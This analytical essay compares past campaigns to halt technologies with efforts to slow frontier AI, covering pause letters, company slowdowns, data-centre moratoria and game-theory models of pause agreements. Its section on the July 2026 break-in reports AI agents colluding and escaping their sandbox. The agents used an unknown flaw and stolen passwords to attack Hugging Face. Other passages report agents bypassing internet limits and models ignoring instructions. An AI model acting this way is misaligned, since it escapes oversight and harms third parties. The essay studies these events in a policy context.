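Eleven cases are too few to show which of the eight features made campaigns succeed. Eight features that are each either present or absent can combine in 256 ways, and eleven cases can cover at most eleven of them. A feature could also seem to matter by luck. If a coin toss decided whether each case had a given feature, that feature would match the results in at least eight of the eleven cases about 11 percent of the time. With eight such features, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one would match that well.

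The features also tend to occur together. A technology still in the laboratory usually has few developers, no customers and no industry to defend it. The recombinant DNA pause and the cancelled flight over Sweden had all of these advantages, so we can't tell from them which mattered most. Finding out would require cases that differ in only one respect, and French and German nuclear power are about the closest available.

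Nobody chose these cases at random. Maas and AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had held back, Harrison looked for protests that might have worked, and Suleyman started from technologies that had spread. A fairer test would start with a list of campaigns compiled without knowing how they ended, including small ones that achieved nothing and that few historians have studied. One reader of Harrison's article suggested that people also overlook protests that win quickly, because the technology later looks as if it had been doomed from the start.

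Some entries in the table could reasonably be different. Almost any technology has a substitute if one accepts a worse product, and an analyst who knows how a campaign ended may be quicker to see a good substitute where the campaign succeeded. Whether few or many organisations had to stop depends on whom one counts. Europe had millions of farmers and shoppers who could have kept GM crops going, but a few supermarket chains made the decision for most of them.

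Researchers disagree on what counts as success. *Go Mobilize* dates Europe's halt on GM crops to 1999–2002, a shorter period than the WTO's panel found or the gap in EU approvals suggests. Depending on the definition, the halt lasted between three and five and a half years. Whether the test ban succeeded depends on whether its purpose was to stop fallout, which it achieved, or to end the arms race, which it did not.

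Whether a campaign counts as a success can depend on the timescale used to judge it. Maas counts the Japanese shoguns' 250-year ban on firearms as a case of restraint, while Suleyman counts Japan's isolation in the same period as a failure because it eventually ended. Both would be successes for someone who wanted a ten-year delay to make a technology safe.

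## What have campaigns to slow AI achieved so far?

Only a few companies train frontier AI, and past campaigns did best when few organisations had to stop. The campaign to slow these companies became widely known in March 2023, and by late 2026 it had the sympathy of many of their staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their training, but mostly in response to security failures. Public protest has had clearer success against data centres.

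### The letter of March 2023

In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If they refused, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter gathered over 50,000 signatures within two months, but no company announced a pause.

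For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month AI pause, received 37 responses and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope that the pause would happen, and a large majority did not share the letter's fear of an apocalypse. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line".

The letter's signatories mainly wanted to make developers, regulators and the public pay attention. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, doubted that companies would pause, because none of them trusted the others to do the same.

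Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course, and only a quarter of the people they emailed replied, so it can't show what most of the 50,000 signatories wanted. But it suggests that fewer people supported the pause itself than signed the letter.

In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. That was close to what the letter asked for, but OpenAI seems to have planned this anyway. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

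Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the question was always what to do with the extra time. He argues that models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair objection to a pause for safety research, but many signatories wanted to give regulators time to act, and regulators could have used the six months.

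### A ban on superintelligence and a conditional pause

The Future of Life Institute went much further in its next major statement, on 22 October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". More than 800 prominent people had signed at the launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The AI Safety Newsletter later counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right.

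Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement set no end date, but it did not cover existing models. Signatories could keep using ChatGPT, which may be one reason it attracted such a broad group. No country has enacted the prohibition.

Stop the AI Race, a street protest group, makes a narrower demand that the chief executive of every major lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab does the same. This fits the collective trap among developers because no company would have to stop alone. The group points out that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would be open to such a pause (SFist's *A 'Stop the AI Race' Rally and Protest Planned Saturday* (2026)).

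The marches have been small. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes Britain's largest AI protest as of early 2026, which drew about 300 people at its peak. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports about 400 people at a march in San Francisco on 11 July, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports over 200.

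Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes sense for a company that fears losing a race, but it also shows how little a voluntary pledge guarantees, because Anthropic could withdraw it just when competition made it hardest to keep.

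### How company staff took up the cause

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They warned that AI systems might soon do much of the work of designing their successors (recursive self-improvement), and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control.

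The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field if that became necessary, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". The Decoder describes the letter as a request for the ability to brake. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an OpenAI statement that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

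Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he said companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
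3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Altman agreed about pacing and promised to match the first step. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*, Altman added that "pacing" does not mean "stopping", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also called for "deliberate pacing".

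President Trump refused and called the fears about AI safety a "hoax", according to Global Times' *Why rivals Altman, Musk and Amodei made a rare joint call* (2026). The article, published in a Chinese state newspaper, also quotes Chinese experts who saw the proposal as part of an American effort to contain China's AI industry. These reactions were a serious setback because Amodei's third step needs both governments. However, the two countries agreed later that month to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

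Others suspected the companies' motives. The investor Michael Burry said slower development would protect established companies just as competitors were catching up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to letting the leading companies regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence if their unreleased models were really dangerous.

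A proposal can be good even if it serves the interests of the people making it. Burry's complaint applies most to rules that would burden newcomers more than leaders, but embedded evaluators would inspect Anthropic and OpenAI first. Karpf's objection is harder to answer, because until governments acted, the companies would decide how much to slow down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published in November, proposed a law that would include audits and "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, but called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei, the most prominent supporter of a slowdown, therefore rejects what the 2023 letter and most of the protesters asked for.

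### What slowed down in 2026, and why

| Slowdown | Length | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic suspends access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models | Several weeks | US export controls |
| OpenAI pauses some training of models meant for release | Two weeks | The July break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Security and alignment problems, including break-ins by its own models |
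| OpenAI pauses training and other work with its most capable models | No fixed end | An agent that got round limits on its internet access |
| OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No fixed end | Tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its instructions |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | At least six weeks | More time for security and alignment |
| New York pauses permits for very large data centres | Up to a year | Opposition over energy, costs and the environment |

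The American government imposed the first of these slowdowns, although Trump opposed slowing AI in general. Nolan reports that the government also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, after officials found that it had capabilities similar to those that worried them in Anthropic's model. The officials were concerned about who could use the models, so the restrictions did not stop either company from training better ones.

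OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes its two-week pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers the broader pause in September, and Reuters reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra a few days later in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. In each case OpenAI gave a specific failure or test result as its reason. It also had business reasons to act, since it would probably lose customers and be held liable in court if its software kept breaking into other people's computers.

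Anthropic's delay in training a new model is the closest any company has come to what campaigners want, because the company said no incident had caused the delay. It moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company will wait longer if its security isn't good enough by then. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, although its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends 60 to 90 days. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, says the company wants its competitors to do the same.

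These delays are small compared with how fast Anthropic is moving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). At that speed, even if all work stopped for six weeks of the year, the other 46 would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Most of Anthropic's work actually continues during these delays.

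The pause in New York, the last entry in the table, is the only one that public pressure clearly produced. Campaigners may deserve some indirect credit for the others. People worried about AI had warned for years about systems escaping their developers' control, so company staff had reason to see the July break-in as more than an ordinary bug. But in his September essay, Amodei lists only recursive self-improvement and the break-in as things that changed his mind. Nobody can tell how he or Altman would have reacted without the campaign.

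### Was the July break-in a warning shot?

During a cybersecurity test in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, and the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*. The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face using stolen passwords and other weaknesses. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

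This fits Harrison's definition of a warning shot. The agents attacked a target nobody had given them, and some ran experiments that hurt their own chances to help the group. In a letter of 4 September, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws used the phrase "warning shot" and asked the companies to slow down together.

But OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so their hacking is less surprising than it would have been from, say, a translation program. Poor isolation may explain much of what happened. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks it doesn't matter politically whether the year's hacks came from uncontrollable technology or negligence. The difference does matter for deciding what to do, because better security might be enough to fix negligence. Amodei worries that a similar swarm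 could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, but the incident didn't show that.

Company conduct changed most after the break-in. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees' statement came a week after OpenAI admitted its role. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

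The campaign grew too. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI, a confederation of groups in 17 countries, doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in. Sign-ups reached 681 in the September week when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The resignation drew far more volunteers than the break-in, though it showed nothing new about the technology. In Harrison's terms, it was a trigger event, like mad cow disease in the campaign against GM crops.

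The break-in may also have been hard to follow. Outlook India reported that the agent belonged to a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, but Hugging Face was a victim of the attack.

It is difficult to say how much the campaigns changed public opinion, because most Americans who worry about AI were worried before 2026. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 50 percent said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023. The jump followed the release of ChatGPT and came in the same year as the pause letter, so the polls don't show how much each contributed. Concern then stayed level for two years while AI improved rapidly.

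Federal law barely changed. In late September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. States passed binding rules on children's chatbots in the same months, but those rules would not have prevented the break-in.

After Three Mile Island, American regulators could impose new requirements on half-built reactors because reactors already needed a licence. No American agency licenses the training of AI models, so even if the break-in persuaded people, no official could respond by ordering OpenAI to meet a new standard before its next training run.

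### The revolt against data centres

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which can use as much electricity as a city. Residents worry about their power bills, water, noise and the character of the neighbourhood. In August 2025 St Charles, Missouri, became one of the first American cities to ban new data centres for a year. By March 2026 legislators in at least 11 states had proposed statewide halts, according to a count by the watchdog group Good Jobs First cited in KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026).

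Local halts to data center construction then spread quickly. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction (Aton (2026), *Coming to a county near you*). In North Carolina alone, more than 30 local governments had adopted pauses since February, according to Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*. Urbano (2026), in *Data Centers*, counted eight new moratoria nationwide in one week of September.

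Opposition has stopped some data centre projects and delayed others. The research service Heatmap Pro counted at least 25 American projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as the year before. Another tracker, Data Center Watch, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025, though about three-quarters of that was only delayed.

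Most local governments choose a temporary halt on data centers because a court would probably strike down a permanent one as an illegal ban on a lawful business, according to The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026). Woodford County, Kentucky, adopted a permanent ban anyway. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a temporary halt after a state senator threatened legal action, and several other places have withdrawn theirs after developers sued. Memphis's city government chose a short pause over a proposed one-year moratorium (BDC Network, *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium*, 2026).

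New York imposed the first statewide halt. In June its legislature passed a one-year moratorium on permits for data centres that draw more than 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed a narrower executive order on 14 July, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*. Oregon's governor later asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium.

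These victories have probably done little to slow AI so far. Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, gives figures for large data centres in three states:

| State | Operating capacity | Planned additions |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 205 megawatts | 9,797 megawatts |
| Texas | 7,036 megawatts | 98,633 megawatts |
| Virginia | 17,378 megawatts | 36,406 megawatts |

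New York has less than 1 percent of the three states' operating capacity and about 7 percent of what developers plan to add. The five largest data centre companies were expected to spend over $600 billion on infrastructure in 2026, 36 percent more than in 2025.

Opponents of nuclear power made reactors more expensive by delaying them, and delays could do the same to data centres. But a reactor has to be close enough to its customers to supply them, while a company can train a model almost anywhere with enough electricity. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina argued against moratoria on these grounds, saying that a data centre the state refused would go to Virginia or overseas. In October, a Virginia state senator proposed a three-year moratorium there, which would be harder for companies to avoid.

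Some politicians have linked opposition to data centres with preventing an AI catastrophe, though most opponents have other aims. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt data centre construction nationwide until Congress passed laws to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June. Neither bill has become law, but according to Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief*, support for a moratorium was "going mainstream" among Democrats by July.

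### How far had earlier movements got by this age?

By December 2026 the campaign that began with the pause letter was three years and nine months old. The nuclear freeze campaign reached that age in September 1983. By then it had held a huge march in New York, won state referendums and got its resolution through the House. No agreement had resulted, and the first treaty came four years later.

Some earlier movements had won more. European campaigners against GM food drove modified soya out of major supermarkets' products and persuaded governments to block new approvals within about three years of the first shipments. West German officials stopped issuing construction licences for reactors about two and a half years after the occupation at Wyhl. The campaign against nuclear testing took about four and a half years, from the accident at Bikini to the voluntary moratorium of 1958.

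The campaign to slow AI has far fewer committed supporters than the freeze movement had, but it may be starting to broaden. The Irreplaceable called for Americans to walk out on 20 October, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page lists the country's largest nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Women's March as partners. WeMove Europe petitioned the EU to lead efforts towards a temporary pause (*AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!*, 2026). But neither group has nearly as much influence as campaigners against GM food had over supermarkets.

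The AI campaign has much more support from inside the industry than most earlier campaigns had. Monsanto never asked governments to help slow the spread of GM crops, and nuclear utilities did not ask for tools to pace reactor construction. The closest precedent is the letter that Paul Berg and his colleagues published in 1974. They stopped their own experiments before asking others to stop, whereas most signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" went back to developing new models.

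## How well do the precedents fit the fear of an AI catastrophe?

Frontier AI partly fits the pattern of the earlier campaigns that succeeded. Only a few companies would have to stop, and outsiders could tell whether they had, at least while training requires huge data centres. But the companies and their customers have only a partial substitute for frontier AI. The feared harm also differs from the harm in almost every earlier case, because a single system might be enough to cause it.

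### Frontier AI, feature by feature

| Feature | Frontier AI in 2026 | Effect on restraint | Earlier case like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese | Helps | CFC producers |
| Visibility | Training needs very large data centres | Helps | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| Supply | A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips | Helps | Supermarket chains and GM food |
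| Insiders | More than 1,200 company staff asked for ways to slow down | Helps | Recombinant DNA |
| Private gain | Very large | Hinders | Textile machines |
| Daily use | Wide and growing | Hinders | CFCs in refrigerators |
| Substitute | Existing models for customers, nothing for developers or armies that want better ones | Mostly hinders | Atomic bombs in 1946 |
| State rivalry | Intense | Hinders | Atomic bombs in 1946 |
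| Copying | Easy once a model exists | Hinders | Encryption software |
| Agreement about the danger | Experts disagree | Hinders | GM crops |

The chip supply may be the most useful of these features. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explains in *The Closing Window* that the factories depend on a handful of suppliers for their memory chips and for the machines that print the circuits. New ways of making chips have usually taken decades to mature, so he doesn't expect this to change soon. Governments could watch a few factories much more easily than they could watch every buyer.

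If governments banned the training of more capable AI systems, customers could keep using the ones they have, which are a better substitute than people usually assume. But a company that has spent billions expecting better models has no such substitute, and neither does an army that thinks its rival will get them first.

No successful campaign in the earlier comparison faced large private profits, wide daily use and intense military rivalry all at once. CFCs were in daily use but gave no military advantage, and few people profited from nuclear tests. People have overcome each obstacle separately, but that is weaker evidence that they could overcome all three together.

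### Why slowing most developers may not be enough

A campaign against nuclear power or modified crops that wins half of what it wants gets about half of the benefit. If a country plans 20 reactors, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, protesters who stop ten of them roughly halve the risk. Any harm from modified crops would also grow with the area planted.

AI may not work like this. Suppose ten companies are trying to build superintelligence, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 65 percent. If a campaign stops nine of them, the chance falls to 10 percent, so partial success would be very valuable.

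But some researchers, such as Aaron Scher, think current methods would almost certainly lead to disaster no matter who used them. If each of ten companies had a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster, stopping nine of them would only reduce the risk from near certainty to 90 percent. Partial success is therefore worth much more if the danger comes from careless companies than if it comes from the technology itself. In the second case, the main benefit of partial success would be delay.

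Mirror bacteria are the closest precedent for the feared AI catastrophe, since one escaped organism might be enough to cause a disaster. But nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, and no large industry wants to.

A dangerous AI system would also be very hard to get rid of. Barnett says a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about one terabyte for the largest open models, so they fit on a portable drive. Developers routinely save many copies during training. A company that deleted a model could not prove that it had kept no copy, whereas a government can destroy a missile in front of foreign inspectors. Barnett thinks governments must prevent the training of such a model, because containing it afterwards would mean monitoring even small groups of chips.

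### RAND's four technologies

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, rates the four technologies that RAND compared with AI on the features he considers most relevant to governing them. The last row below applies his features to frontier AI, which he did not rate:

| Technology | Serious safety or security risk | Both civilian and military uses | Expensive to compete | Physical parts that governments can control |
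|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering (around 1975) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Disputed | Yes | Yes, for now | Chips, but not finished models |

Vermeer thinks the right precedent depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, governments could borrow from nuclear agreements. If it poses little risk, they could mostly leave it to engineers and companies, as the American government did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, he prefers the approach taken with genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies helped researchers agree on rules.

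Frontier AI could move from the first group to the last. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Training that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years at the lowest rate, or fewer than 30 in two years at the highest. The range is so wide that nobody can say how long nuclear-style controls on chips would work.

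Vermeer treats encryption as a cautionary tale. Until the 1970s, encryption was almost entirely a government business. Then academic researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared that it would no longer be able to read them. It tried and failed to stop the government from funding the research. It then warned an engineering society that a conference on the subject would break arms export rules. The warning led to hearings in Congress. In 1979 the agency began to discuss its concerns openly, and academics accepted a limited security review of their research.

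That agreement did not last. For about two decades the government classified encryption products as munitions, and companies could sell strong encryption abroad only under conditions such as keeping a spare key for officials with authority to request it. As banks and shops moved online, they needed the products the government was restricting. In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. New legislation and court rulings on free speech weakened the controls, and the government dismantled most of them within a few years.

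Vermeer thinks the export controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the most determined people got it anyway. There is some evidence that American software companies lost business to foreign rivals. Engineers also built weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and researchers were still finding security holes linked to them in 2015 and 2023.

Encryption is a good precedent for attempts to contain a finished AI model, because both are software, but a much worse one for attempts to prevent training. One programmer with an ordinary computer could write an encryption program, but nobody can yet train a frontier model that way.

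Vermeer also concludes that a moratorium on AI is unlikely to succeed without consensus about the risks. He contrasts the 2023 pause letter, which companies ignored, with the recombinant DNA moratorium, which he says rested on broad agreement about the risks. But Paul Berg saw no real danger at first, and James Watson soon wanted to drop the restrictions. The scientists agreed more about the value of a short wait than about the danger. Europe's halt on GM crops had even less scientific consensus behind it. Consensus probably matters more when those asked to pause have more to lose, as AI companies and rival governments would.

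Vermeer allows that an incident that made people starkly aware of catastrophic risk could change the outcome. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 led companies to pause some of their work, but it did not create a consensus that AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Does a useful analogy need close similarity?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are physical objects that governments developed, while AI is general-purpose software developed mostly by companies. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not closely similar. She finds that writers use nuclear history to widen the range of proposals people will consider, to supply concepts, and to warn against mistakes.

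Her claim is most convincing as a reason to consider a wider range of proposals. The Baruch Plan shows that senior officials once seriously considered putting a dangerous technology under international control. That makes it harder to dismiss a similar proposal for AI as unthinkable, however different the two technologies are. But the precedent doesn't show that such a proposal would work, and the Baruch Plan failed.

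Borrowed concepts need more care. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear power will attack if the other can destroy it in return. In their version, "mutual assured AI malfunction", no country tries to dominate the world with superintelligence because its rivals would sabotage the project. But a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, while a rival would have to find and disable an AI project before it succeeded. The nuclear concept helps people ask what would keep rivals from racing, but they need facts about AI to answer that question.

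A past failure can serve as a warning only if its cause is also present in the new case. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies obtained American atomic bomb secrets. Ord concluded that even very tight security would leave rival AI teams close behind the leader, with little time for last-minute safety research. This lesson depends on AI secrets leaking as readily as bomb secrets did, which seems plausible because a trained model is so easy to copy.

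Hatz adds that it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Many of the works she reviewed reach this conclusion about the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, because inspectors can track uranium more easily than software. This valid finding comes from studying how software differs from uranium, and nuclear history supplied only the policy to examine.

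Hatz is therefore right about analogies as a source of ideas and questions. But a campaigner who cites the 1963 test ban as evidence that an AI pause would hold is making a prediction, which requires the pause to resemble the ban in the features that made the ban hold. We can't tell from her review how often nuclear comparisons mislead people, because she looked for works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI.

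### Learning by waiting or by doing

Some researchers use mathematical models to study restraint without relying on precedents. *Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), starts from the fact that people learn about a technology both by doing (building or using more of it) and by waiting for its effects to appear. Learning by doing is risky if the step is irreversible, while waiting delays the benefits.

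Suppose a new AI system would bring society 100 points of benefit if safe and 300 points of harm if dangerous, and there is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now is worth 20 points on average. Suppose waiting a year reduces both the benefit and the harm by a tenth, but society learns whether the system is safe. Society then releases it only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 72 points on average. If society learns nothing during the year and releases the system anyway, waiting is worth 18 points, slightly less than releasing it now.

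If the company would get all the benefit but suffer only a tenth of the harm, releasing the system now would be worth 74 points to the company. It would therefore release it now, even though society would do much better to wait.

Koh and Sanguanmoo study what a regulator should do about such a company when the company may also know more than the regulator does. Their answer is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance by each date, which the regulator changes as evidence comes in. They prove two results:

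1. The speed limit gives society the best guarantee in the worst case, however the company learns. It works for any company that would gain more from success, or lose less from failure, than society would. Such a company tends to go too fast, so if it chooses to stay below the limit, it probably has a good reason.
2. If the technology can advance only in a finite number of steps, this is the only policy with that guarantee which the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. That matters because promises of restraint often fail when they become costly, as Anthropic's pledge to pause did.

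Officials relaxed the recombinant DNA rules as experiments turned out to be safe. Much of the reassurance came from experiments done under those rules, and much less came from the seven-month pause.

The results depend on a regulator that can measure how advanced the technology is and enforce the cap. They also apply to one company, so they do not cover a race with a foreign rival. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the cap should be. Learning by doing also helps only if people survive their mistakes, which they may not in a catastrophe.

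Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. Even without the break-in, a good outcome would not show that the risk was worth taking. In their own theory, the right limit depends on what the regulator knew at the time.

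### How long could a joint pause hold?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) asks when two rival countries would keep an agreement to pause. He imagines a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, which become less useful as the gap closes. If the leader stopped, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up, not six.

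Suppose both countries pause but keep acquiring chips, so that their computing power doubles every six months. The visible gap between their AI systems stays the same. But a follower that began to cheat after a year would have more computing power than one that cheated at the start, and would catch up in 8.6 months. If it began after two years, it would catch up in 5.7 months. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to discover the cheating and respond.

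Gan combines this with a game in which each country gets 2.5 points if both keep the pause and 1 point if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 points if its rival doesn't respond in time, but if the rival catches it, both go back to racing and get 1 point. With a 32 percent chance of getting caught, cheating is worth an average of 2.5 points, the same as keeping the agreement. Monitoring therefore doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating.

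Monitoring costs money, though, and it must become more intensive as the time to respond shrinks. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 points it gains from the pause. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement can hold only while the follower needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is true until month 18.9. The date changes a great deal with his assumptions:

| Assumption | Last month in which the pause can hold |
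|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

Gan chose the points for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. Even within his range, the pause ends well before the five years proposed by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The agreement is also fragile, because if each country expects the other to race, both will race. And a country that cheated despite the 32 percent risk would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

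His example also assumes that a country gains something decisive from a temporary lead. If all that mattered was who first built AI better than the top human experts, the follower would have no reason to cheat, because in his calculation the leader would restart and still build it first.

The results depend on how dangerous development is. Gan also tries a version in which full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. At first the leader would rather stay paused than restart such a dangerous race, so the follower could cheat without fear of a response. Safety research gradually makes the threat to restart believable by making a race less dangerous, but the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

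Gan's argument implies that an agreement that controlled new chips could last much longer than one that only banned training. He gets 12 months by assuming that the follower's computing power keeps growing while it catches up. If its research capacity grew only half as fast, the follower would need 13.3 months. If a secret programme could get no more computing power, the follower would need longer still, and that time would not shrink as the pause went on.

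### Keeping the option to stop

Barnett wants governments to prepare for such controls even if they don't want a halt yet. He proposes that they track existing chips, keep chip-making equipment in few countries, develop ways to check what chips are doing, require companies to report what their models can do, and share information with rivals. If they later decided on a halt, they could ban training above a set amount of computing power and let people keep using existing systems.

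Barnett argues for acting early because governments could reverse some losses but not others. A government that refuses foreign inspectors can later admit them, and a company can lose its political influence. But nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient training method, or recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded. Nobody knows in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first dangerous one. Barnett concludes that governments should not wait for a clear signal, because it may come too late.

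This is a good argument for tracking chips, which would help with many kinds of regulation without committing anyone to a halt. Confining chip-making to a few countries is more contentious. Hatz notes that controls run by a group of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a complaint critics also make about nuclear rules. Export controls could also antagonise China, whose cooperation Barnett's plan needs.

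Barnett thinks a halt of more than a few months would require governments to restrict research that makes AI more capable or easier to train on scattered chips, perhaps by interviewing researchers regularly. The ozone treaty included nothing nearly as intrusive. Scientists and Congress resisted the NSA's attempt to restrict encryption research, and American courts would probably hear similar free speech challenges to restrictions on AI research.

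### Would a pause backfire?

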